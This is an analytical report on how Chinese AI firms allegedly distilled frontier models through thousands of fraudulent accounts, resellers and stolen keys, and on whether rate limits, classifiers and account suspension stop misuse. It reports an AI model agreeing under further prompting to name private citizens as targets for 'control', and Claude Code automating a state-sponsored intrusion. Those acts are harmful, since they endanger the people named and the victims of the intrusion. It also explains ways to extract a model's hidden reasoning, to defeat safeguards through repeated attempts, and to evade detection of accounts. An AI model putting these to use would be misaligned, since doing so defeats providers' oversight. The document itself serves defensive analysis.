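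With a lag of six to seven months, defenders would have had 63 to 93 days to report holes. The useful part of the head start therefore differs by a factor of three or four between the published estimates. According to The Decoder, AISI has also warned, based on its own figures, that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

The repair times in this example are guesses, and critical holes in a browser often get fixed within days. The 10,000 holes that Glasswing's members found may take much longer, since many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers who can fix only a limited number at a time. For those programs, helping the maintainers with repairs could do more good than withholding the model from everyone else for another month.

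## How have companies with many accounts got past the limits?

The copiers that Anthropic has described targeted models on general sale, where anyone with an account can send requests up to that account's limit. They used many accounts, often thousands, and usually sent a modest number of requests through each, so the limits seldom stopped them. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published figures for such campaigns since February 2026, and three US security agencies have accused six Chinese companies by name.

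Microsoft's security researchers saw signs of DeepSeek's alleged harvesting from OpenAI in 2024, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically and used third-party routers to get around its access restrictions.

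### The first figures

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google usually summarizes. The questions covered many kinds of tasks, and Google concluded that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

Google said its systems recognized the campaign in real time and "lowered the risk", which does not mean that the sender got nothing. It did not name the sender or say how many accounts were involved. One account limited to 60 requests a minute could send 100,000 prompts in about 28 hours, so the sender may have needed only one. Google attributed extraction attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world and did not single out China.

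Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills it wanted | Grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
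| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions, which it based partly on internet addresses and, in some cases, on information from other companies that had seen the same operators on their platforms.

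MiniMax's campaign made up nearly four-fifths of the total. Anthropic detected it before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could follow the campaign through to the launch. DeepSeek's campaign was tiny by comparison, but some of its requests were probably more valuable than ordinary questions. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning and reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers.

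The companies reached Claude through resellers that operated without Anthropic's consent. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' copying requests with those of unrelated customers, so any one account would have shown a good deal of ordinary use. Replacements for banned accounts appeared within hours, according to Just Security.

### Spring and summer 2026

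In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to avoid detection while they extracted capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, cites a letter that Anthropic sent to US lawmakers in June. According to the letter, operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models, generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic says this is the largest campaign it has measured.

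In its September report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million in one day. Its earlier count was 28.8 million, for a period that overlaps this one by about five weeks. If the earlier count was complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the other eight weeks, an average of about 2.2 million a day, which is not far below the peak. That is possible, but Anthropic may also have recognized more of the earlier traffic once it knew what to look for.

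Alibaba wanted Claude's reasoning on software engineering and on long tasks that an agent carries out by itself. Its software added a fixed instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and Alibaba fine-tuned its own models on the results. It also used Claude as an ordinary coding assistant for the engineering behind those models. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

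Moonshot got good prompts for free by secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude. These customers thought the answers came from Moonshot's Kimi model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

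A provider would have trouble telling the forwarded requests from genuine use, since most came from people who wanted help with real work. The requests also gave the copier plenty of good questions, and a shortage of these can limit copying more than any cap does. Forwarding the requests also compromised customers' privacy. Anthropic found internal code and live passwords from several Chinese companies in them, and surveillance data from a user it thought was probably connected with the Chinese military.

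The relay accounted for a small part of the more than 23 million exchanges between May and July that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot. DeepSeek also forwarded its customers' requests, choosing customers who used certain coding tools. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, or about 864,000 a day. That daily average is more than five times the total Anthropic reported in February for DeepSeek's earlier campaign.

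Zhipu used only 273 accounts over ten days to collect reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in the step that cleaned this reasoning for training. It attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same period, most of them also for cleaning, so an exchange in these totals is not always a new training example.

Xiaomi, which makes phones as well as the MiMo models, saved its customers' conversations with MiMo and sent them to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic counted over 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts in 20 days. It suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo to attract software developers whose conversations it could use, because most of the copying began just as the trial was ending. The timing is consistent with this, but companies also offer free trials for other reasons.

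Copiers can also do without accounts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. The vendors got the transcripts from apps and routing services that had recorded their users' conversations. Anthropic also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic took the absence of MiniMax's own models as a sign that the business existed to gather training data. In both arrangements, other people send the requests, each within their own limits, and the copier gets the text afterwards.

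### OpenAI's four weeks in July

OpenAI's figures are much smaller. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, describes an attempt to extract protected reasoning. The activity began at a low level on 1 July, and on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 matching requests from more than 4,000 users. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users and said it had stopped the whole cluster by 28 July.

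OpenAI gives a customer's software an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the software sends back with its next request so the model can continue its work. The operators tried to get a model to reveal the contents of this copy in a different conversation. They did not break the encryption, and OpenAI has since fixed the weakness. Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of using a similar method on Claude.

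OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The 16,000 requests may therefore have produced far fewer than 16,000 pieces of reasoning. Even a few thousand could help a student model that nearly has the skill already.

### A few requests from each account

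Dividing the number of requests by the number of accounts shows how few requests each account had to make on average. Many of the published figures are rounded or minimums, so the results are approximate.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February account | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 | Length not published |
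| Alibaba, 45 days to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,152 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 857 | 857 |
| Zhipu, reasoning clean-up, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,823 | 282 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 267 | 13 |
| Moonshot's relay, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | Under 6 |
| OpenAI's July spike, two days | 16,000 | 4,000 users | 4 | 2 |

Under Anthropic's lowest standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5, an account could now send its 667 requests in ten seconds, or in 100 seconds if the answers averaged 1,000 tokens. The limits were probably different during the campaigns, but they would have had to be thousands of times lower to matter.

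Moonshot's relay averaged fewer than six requests a day per account, and the July spike against OpenAI averaged two. A daily cap low enough to stop either would also block people who ask a chatbot just a few questions a day. Customers would leave, and the copier could get around the cap by using more accounts.

### What the averages leave out

The accounts were not all used equally. In February Anthropic said that Moonshot had used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means fewer than a thousand, the average was at least 3,400 exchanges per account, or at least five times the average for the three companies together. Some accounts may have come close to a limit while thousands of others were barely used.

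Averages over a whole campaign also don't show how long each account lasted. If each of Alibaba's 25,000 accounts worked for only three days before Anthropic banned it or the operators abandoned it, about 1,670 would have been active on average on each of the 45 days, and each would have sent 384 requests a day instead of 26. Alibaba's busiest day gives a better idea of what an account did while in use.

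The division counts only requests that Anthropic attributed to a particular company. Some accounts in these networks also served other customers, so their total use was higher. Anthropic found that some accounts carrying Alibaba's requests also carried DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's.

Even so, the highest daily average in the table is 857 requests, fewer than a developer with a busy coding agent may send. The averages understate how busy the accounts were, but a limit low enough to stop the busiest would also have interrupted some ordinary customers.

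### How many accounts a copier needs

Let Q be the number of requests a copier wants to make, c the most that one account may send in a day, and T the number of days available. One account can send c·T requests in that time, and N accounts can send N·c·T. Setting this equal to Q gives the number of accounts needed:

N = Q / (c·T)

To make 13 million requests in 30 days, the copier needs 434 accounts if each is capped at 1,000 requests a day, or 4,334 if the cap is 100. Spreading the requests over 60 days halves the number of accounts needed. The reseller with more than 20,000 accounts could have made all 13 million requests in 30 days unless the cap was below 22 a day.

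The formula assumes that every account stays open until the end. If accounts last only L days before the provider bans them, each one delivers c·L answers, and the copier needs Q / (c·L) accounts in total. That total doesn't depend on T, so a copier who takes longer needs fewer accounts at any one time but the same number overall.

If an account costs p dollars to obtain, the cap adds p / (c·L) dollars to the price of each answer. The table shows the total for 13 million answers under a cap of 1,000 a day, using invented prices to show how the result changes.

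| Cost of one account | Accounts last ten days (1,300 needed) | Accounts last one day (13,000 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| $1, for a new email address and little else | $1,300 | $13,000 |
| $50, for a borrowed identity | $65,000 | $650,000 |
| $500, for a registered company | $650,000 | $6.5 million |

At two cents' worth of tokens per exchange, the copier would pay $260,000 to use the model. Buying accounts at a dollar each would add little to that, even if the provider banned them daily. Accounts that cost $500 and last ten days would add $650,000, more than tripling the total. That extra $650,000 may still be a good price for a company that would otherwise spend many millions on training.

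Banning accounts after one day instead of ten has the same effect on the copier as cutting the cap to a tenth. But a lower cap also affects all legitimate heavy users, while faster detection affects only those the provider wrongly bans. Finding fraudulent accounts sooner is therefore likely to do more good than lowering the cap.

Cheap accounts also explain why the copiers used so many of them so lightly. If accounts had cost $50 each, the 24,000 in Anthropic's February report would have cost $1.2 million, or 7.5 cents per exchange. At that price, a copier would probably have bought fewer accounts and used each one more, so the accounts would have reached the limits more often and been easier to notice.

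### Access at a discount

Using extra accounts may save a copier money if it buys access through the Chinese grey market. Uren, drawing partly on a study of the market by Zilan Qian, reports that resellers there sell access to Claude for as much as 70 to 90 percent below the official price. At those discounts the $260,000 bill falls to between $26,000 and $78,000, and the reseller takes care of replacing the accounts.

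Resellers can sell so cheaply because they don't pay full price. They share one subscription among several customers, use up free credits for new accounts, and sell records of their customers' exchanges to companies that train models. Anthropic says they also use stolen payment cards and API keys. The provider, fraud victims and honest subscribers who don't use their full allowances therefore all help pay for the discount.

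The market also serves students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China who can't buy Claude directly. Uren expects it to outlast most government measures because so many ordinary customers finance it, and he may well be right. Those customers' requests also make a copier's requests harder to spot.

Identity checks raise the resellers' costs, but forged documents are already on sale, and some agents recruit real people in poorer countries to pass the checks. The going rate for a recruit would be the most useful number for judging identity checks, because it is close to p in the formula.

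Uren says some resellers charge for a leading model but pass the request to a cheaper one. A copier who trained a student model on those answers would be copying the cheaper model instead.

### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) in a joint advisory of copying variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying.

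The agencies described several routes to the models. Some requests went through the AI companies' own APIs, and some through cloud platforms that offer the same models. Others went through aggregators, which offer many companies' models and automatically obscure who the user is, or through the grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations". The companies evading the limits also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If a provider blocked one route, these companies' software could switch to another automatically.

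Any limit applies only to the route where a provider enforces it. If a company gets 1,000 answers a day through each of four routes run by different operators, nobody sees the total of 4,000 unless the operators compare their records.

The agencies recommended that AI companies look for abnormal prompts, accounts and networks, including accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription and those with traffic on the scale of a large business. They also recommended that companies subtly alter their answers when they suspect copying, to make the answers less useful as training data. Finally, they recommended that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators share information so that they can recognize a campaign spread across all of them.

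Looking for very heavy use might have caught some of Alibaba's accounts on their busiest day, but it would have missed an average account in Moonshot's relay. To find accounts like that, a provider would have to link them to one another. Altering answers depends on the provider already knowing whom to suspect, and the copier in Libon and colleagues' experiments recovered much of the loss.

The agencies went further than the companies by calling distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, not just a supplement to it. The size of the campaigns can't prove this, because a company may collect a lot of data and gain little from it. Just Security, which argues for sanctions against the Chinese companies, acknowledges that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

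The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies said that DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of those they listed is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the period they gave ends too early. This doesn't refute the accusation, but it is a careless mistake when readers have to trust evidence they can't see.

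### Attribution and denials

Anthropic's evidence for naming companies includes metadata that leads to particular researchers. This is a stronger kind of evidence than a Chinese internet address, which any of the resellers' customers might have had. But Anthropic has not published the metadata, so outsiders cannot check how many of the 16 million exchanges it ties to named staff, and how many Anthropic added because they resembled the rest.

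The shared networks make this step harder. When one pool of accounts carries requests for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, knowing who runs the accounts doesn't reveal which company sent a given request. The provider has to sort the requests by wording or timing, and will attribute some to the wrong company.

OpenAI was more cautious about the July campaign. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told CyberScoop that it would share nothing more "for security reasons" (*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, 2026). The method alone can't identify Moonshot, because Anthropic said DeepSeek had used it too. Tom's Hardware reported that independent security researchers also tested a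 related weakness in early July. Some of the first low-volume traffic could have been theirs, but they seem unlikely to account for 4,000 users three weeks later.

OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Moonshot of similar conduct in the same summer, which makes the charge more believable. The two accusations are weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because the companies exchange information about such campaigns and each may have known whom the other suspected.

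Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The American agencies later said that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable went on sale in June and K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to collect and use the data. Anthropic had also suspended Fable for part of that time. That would be long enough for some late fine-tuning but hardly for building a whole model. So Moonshot's denial and the agencies' claim could both be true, if "created" means building the whole model.

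Chinese officials rejected the accusations. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's April claims "pure slander". China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the agencies' advisory lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Neither statement deals with the account numbers or the metadata.

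The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic used its February figures to argue for American export controls on advanced chips because, it said, Chinese progress depends partly on copying. In its June letter, it asked for penalties against the companies responsible. Just Security also discusses the charge that the accusers are hypocritical, since American companies trained their own models on text scraped from the internet. That charge is relevant to whether the copying should be called theft, but not to whether it happened.

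Nearly all the figures are the providers' own counts of what they noticed, so the true total is probably higher. The counts would leave out operators who made fewer mistakes than the DeepSeek and Moonshot operators, and anyone whose exchanges a provider mistook for an ordinary customer's.

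## Do volume limits stop harmful use that needs few requests?

A volume limit rarely stops someone who needs only a few answers, because any limit that leaves a service usable allows more than that. It also does less than one might expect against fraud, propaganda and hacking, where abusers send far more requests. The misuse cases Anthropic published in September 2026 include enough figures to compare usage with the limits for several kinds of harm.

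### How many requests each harm takes

| Harmful use | Volume | Who sent the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fake dating apps | 2.36 million messages in two weeks | One studio, through many throwaway organizations |
| About 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles | One account |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | One person with 29 accounts |
| Planning of bird flu experiments | Thousands of messages over several weeks | One researcher |
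| Grant application for poxvirus research | About an hour's work | One customer of a reseller |

The dating apps come closest to the kind of abuse that a limit can stop. A studio in China ran more than 20 of them and advertised them as fully human, while Claude wrote messages from more than 4,700 invented people to at least 25,000 real users. If each message took one request, the studio sent about 117 requests a minute, or 3 percent of the 4,000 that Anthropic's lowest standard limits now allow for Claude Opus 5.5.

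A weekly cap would have been a bigger obstacle. The studio sent about 1.18 million messages a week, about eight times as many as a firm that sends 60 requests a minute through a forty-hour week. But the studio could have stayed under a cap set at that firm's level by using nine accounts, and it was already rotating through many.

Propaganda takes fewer requests than the number of posts suggests. A Kenyan operator had Claude write tweets in batches of 50. The man behind the Bangladeshi news asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, so he needed only about 100 batches, or three or four per account, to produce the output Anthropic counted. Anthropic says he rotated accounts to evade both limits and detection. Either he produced much more than Anthropic found, or detection worried him more than the limits did. Most of the propaganda in the report drew little or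 no genuine engagement, so the operators seem to have lacked readers rather than text.

No usable volume limit would block a request and a few retries. In one low-volume case, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application, including the experimental design, in about an hour. The research concerned poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, though Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. In another case, a user linked to a Chinese police academy asked for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

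The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the damage. One subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned him, but the finished system runs on local models and doesn't need Claude.

### Espionage at the pace of a coding agent

Long hacking operations need many requests compared with a chat, but not compared with software development. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

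According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign*, the hackers targeted about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. They used Claude Code to automate 80 to 90 percent of the intrusion work, from studying the targets to preparing stolen data for removal. Claude Code made thousands of requests, sometimes several per second.

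An ordinary developer's coding agent can also generate thousands of requests. The group's pace of several requests per second is far below a limit of 4,000 a minute (about 67 per second). Limits may have been lower in 2025, but a limit tight enough to stop the group would have stopped many programmers too. The pace shows that software sent the requests, but software also sends most API traffic.

Slowing an intruder can still help the victim. In one intrusion that Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters, the attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If a limit made the AI's part of the work ten times slower, the same steps could take more than a day, giving the victim more time to notice and shut the attacker out. But the provider would have to impose the same delay on every customer whose work looks similar.

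Limits on sustained use are better suited to stopping people who search for security holes around the clock. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose agents kept looking for holes while the operators were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown in a month. The weekly caps that Anthropic introduced for subscribers in 2025 restrict this kind of constant background use, although their purpose was to save capacity. Customers can avoid them by paying for the API.

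### What repeated attempts add

Volume matters even to a person who wants a single answer, because safeguards fail occasionally and more attempts give that person more chances to get past them.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time someone asks. The chance that it refuses once is 1 − p, and the chance that it refuses n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

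1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses p = 0.1 percent, or one failure in 1,000 attempts. The last column applies to a provider that suspends each account after about six attempts.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one harmful answer | Time at 60 requests a minute | Accounts needed at six attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6% | 6 seconds | 1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1 minute 40 seconds | 17 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 167 |
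| 3,000 | 95% | 50 minutes | 500 |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in a small number of attempts n is close to n times p, so halving the number of attempts roughly halves the risk. But a rate limit of 60 requests a minute allows 1,000 attempts in under 17 minutes. Limiting someone to 100 attempts a month would require a cap of about three requests a day.

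The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened before, but real attempts often aren't. A measured failure rate of 0.1 percent could mean that every wording of a question works one time in 1,000. It could also mean that one wording in 1,000 always works and the others never do. In that case, repeating the same wording is nearly useless, but a person who tries many wordings may find one that works every time.

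Anthropic reports a similar case, in which an unnamed AI laboratory trying to copy Claude sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory then used the few techniques that had worked in a larger campaign. At 60 requests a minute, the test would have taken about three hours and 20 minutes.

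The formula can still serve as a ceiling. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026), a study of how models leak their training data, proves this for attempts to extract a particular passage. If p is the highest chance of success that any single attempt could have, no series of n attempts can have a higher chance of success than 1 − (1 − p)^n, even if the person learns from each failure. To calculate this ceiling, a provider would need to know p for the best possible attempt, which will usually be higher than the average success rate in its own tests.

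### Failures too rare to show up in tests

If a model fails once in a million requests, a provider that tests it with 1,000 questions will probably see no failures and may conclude that there are none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate such risks before a model goes on sale.

Jones and colleagues start from each question's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most questions and much larger for a few. As testers try more questions, the largest probability they have seen tends to rise, and Jones and colleagues found that it does so predictably. A developer can therefore extend the pattern beyond the test. They forecast several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test had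 used.

A test of a million questions could help forecast failures across a billion. Such forecasts matter because a limit on each account does not cap the provider's total requests. If a million customers send 100 requests each, the model answers 100 million, and a failure that occurs once in a million requests will happen about 100 times. Most of those customers were not looking for a harmful answer, which makes the failures less dangerous. Someone who is looking for one chooses unusual questions, so a forecast based on ordinary questions may understate the risk from that person.

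### Extracting training data

Liu, Evans and Xiong studied a harm that can depend heavily on the number of queries. Language models sometimes reproduce training data word for word, including emails, code and long stretches of text, and this can expose private information or infringe copyright. The researchers tested open models, mainly GPT-2 and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, instead of commercial APIs because they needed to control what the interface revealed.

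They express the difficulty of extracting a passage as a number b, meaning that the best possible attacker needs 2^b queries on average. To estimate b, they check where each token of the passage ranks among the model's predictions. If the correct token ranks first, the attacker can always get it. If it ranks second, the attacker gets it at most half the time. Multiplying these chances over the whole passage gives the chance of extracting it in one attempt.

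An attacker trying to extract a 50-token passage needs only one query if the model ranks the correct token first every time. If the correct token ranks second in ten places and first everywhere else, each query has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the passage, and at 4,000 requests a minute the attacker could expect to extract it in about 15 seconds. If the correct token ranks second in 32 places, he needs about 4.3 billion queries, which would take two years at the same rate. A query limit therefore protects only passages that the model has memorized poorly.

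The limit is also a coarse control, because each increase of one in b doubles the number of queries needed. Halving a cap therefore protects only one more value of b. Under a weekly cap of 144,000 queries, which our busy firm would just reach, any passage with b up to 17 could still be reached in about a week.

The experiments on the Llama model are consistent with this. When the model always chose its most probable next token, it gave the same output every time, so extra queries extracted nothing new and a cap would not have reduced extraction. When it chose at random from its 40 most probable tokens, more queries extracted more, but the extractable share levelled off at about 1.5 percent of passages by 100,000 queries because some correct tokens were not among the 40.

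Liu, Evans and Xiong also tested defences for protecting a collection of books. In the original Llama model, an attacker could extract 20 percent of passages at the b = 32 level. After two rounds of further training, one to follow instructions and one to discourage copying text, the share fell to 0.4 percent. Adding limits on the API cut it to 0.03 percent.

The training therefore reduced the risk fiftyfold, and the API limits reduced it about thirteenfold more. But Liu, Evans and Xiong give no figure for the limits alone, and they do not make clear whether they limited the number of queries or the number of token probabilities the API returned. The result is good evidence for combining defences but weak evidence for query caps in particular. Liu, Evans and Xiong also point out that such controls depend on the provider being able to tell which individual sent each query.

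### Suspending an account after a few flags

A usage cap counts every request. A provider can instead use a classifier (a separate model that labels requests or answers) to flag only the requests that look abusive, and suspend the account after a few flags.

Suppose a person repeatedly tries to get a harmful answer, the classifier flags half of his failed attempts, and the provider suspends his account at the third flag. He gets about six attempts on average. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of success, his chance of getting a harmful answer before the suspension is about 0.6 percent, compared with 63 percent if he could make 1,000 attempts. A lifetime cap of six requests per account would have the same effect, but that is too few for honest customers. Suspension doesn't affect customers whose requests the classifier doesn't flag.

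Classifiers make mistakes, so the provider also has to decide how long a flag should count. A user who sends 20 harmless requests a day to a system that wrongly flags one in 1,000 will get his third flag after about 150 days on average, so if flags never expired, the provider would eventually suspend nearly everybody. If flags expire after 30 days, he still has a 2.3 percent chance of suspension in a given month. With a classifier that wrongly flags one request in 10,000, that chance falls to about one in 30,000.

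Heavy users collect false flags much faster. A firm that sends 60 harmless requests a minute would collect three within an hour, even if the classifier wrongly flags only one request in 1,000. Before suspending such a firm, the provider has to consider the share of its requests that were flagged, weigh the seriousness of each flag, or have a person review the case. All three options allow more attempts by an abuser whose requests are part of a large customer's traffic.

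Suspending an account also depends on its use looking suspicious. Claude's classifiers did not block the poxvirus application, partly because it proposed to weaken a virus. The dating apps' instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and Anthropic says no single conversation could have revealed the deception. When the classifiers did recognize the danger, they mattered more than any volume limit. They blocked the bird flu researcher's work on Anthropic's stronger models, so he sent his thousands of messages to two of the weakest, which Anthropic judged gave him mainly clerical help.

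A banned user can open another account. In May 2026, after a classifier blocked a request about making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks he was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

Replacement accounts are an expense for someone who needs many attempts. If each account allows six attempts before it is suspended, 1,000 attempts take 167 accounts. At $1 per account, that is $167. If each account instead requires a borrowed identity, at an assumed price of $50, the total is $8,350. Suspension therefore works best together with identity checks, which make each replacement account more expensive.

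### Stolen keys

An abuser can avoid these costs by using someone else's account. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to compromise a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a nonprofit. One of them also used it to develop a shop for stolen payment cards that posed as a French police site. Anthropic says the criminals took all their keys from customers' systems, not its own.

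According to Anthropic, a thief can sell such a key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and the provider's records attribute those attacks to the owner.

Someone who steals a key also gets the owner's limits. Suppose a thief takes one from Ines Varga's security firm after the firm has reached Grow, OpenAI's highest standard tier. The thief can send 40 times as many tokens a minute as a new customer and spend up to $200,000 a month instead of $500, minus whatever the firm uses itself. The firm earned these limits with a good payment record, but the thief gets them without having paid anything.

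A thief who steals a key also gets the verification and any approval for security work that come with it. The account's good standing also helps him when a classifier flags his requests, because a reviewer would expect attack code from a firm that tests security.

Suspending the account would stop the thief, but it would also shut down Ines's business. The provider can cancel just the stolen key if it can tell which one he is using and Ines can replace it quickly. But he may have more than one. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. He alternated between keys and mixed his requests in with the owners' own. He got inside at least 14 of 42 organizations he targeted.

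Comparing each customer's traffic with its own past catches a thief who sends many requests. But if the owner sends 144,000 requests a week and the thief adds 1,000, the total rises by 0.7 percent, which is probably less than its normal variation. At the failure rate in the table above, those 1,000 requests would give the thief a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The owner's spending cap limits the bill but doesn't prevent the harm.

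Some people steal keys to AI models more for the owner's privileges than for free use. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI company's automated evaluation system into handing over the company's keys to several providers' models, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. His stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says all of them failed.

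Some groups steal AI keys and logins only to sell them, often through brokers to the unauthorized resellers that also serve people copying models. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. The owner of a stolen login may already have passed the identity check, so the price of stolen logins limits how much verification can add to the cost of a replacement account.

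## What do providers add when limits are not enough?

A stolen or borrowed account looks legitimate when a provider examines it alone, and at a few requests a day it stays well below any limit. Providers have therefore started to look for the operator behind a group of accounts. They have also changed the model's replies so that anyone copying the model undetected gets less from each one.

### From one account to one operator

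Shared payment methods, identical patterns of requests and matching hours of activity exposed DeepSeek's accounts, which should have belonged to unrelated users. Anthropic thought the operators were spreading requests across accounts to get more answers without being noticed.

Near-identical prompts are another clue. Anthropic published an approximate version of one it had seen many times, an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its findings with complete reasoning. Anybody might send that once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are unlikely to be a coincidence. American security agencies also advise watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, which providers can detect without reading the prompts.

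Suppose accounts A and B use the same payment card, B and C connect from the same internet address, and C and D send almost the same prompt within a second of each other. Nothing connects A to D directly, but the chain suggests that one operator runs all four. The provider can then apply one cap to their combined use. A thousand linked accounts, each sending 500 requests a day, would make 3.5 million requests a week. That is seven times the weekly cap of 500,000 that would stretch the largest of the February campaigns over six months.

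Some of these links also connect honest customers. Students at one university share an internet address, and a firm's employees share a payment card. Ines Varga's firm and a competitor may use the same testing tool, which adds the same instruction at the top of every request. A provider therefore needs several links, or an unusual one, before it acts.

A copier can also remove links between its accounts by using a different payment card for each one and adding random delays. Anthropic found Moonshot's campaign harder to recognize because it used several types of account. Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification at sign-up for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which fraudulent operators had exploited most.

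### Recognizing a copier by the questions

Researchers have tried to detect copying from the queries themselves. In 2019 Mika Juuti and colleagues published PRADA, a detector designed for copies of image classifiers. It measures the distances between a customer's queries, which tend to form a bell curve for ordinary images. Copiers often made new images by slightly altering old ones, which distorted the curve. PRADA tracks each customer separately, so a copier who spreads queries across enough accounts might never trigger an alarm.

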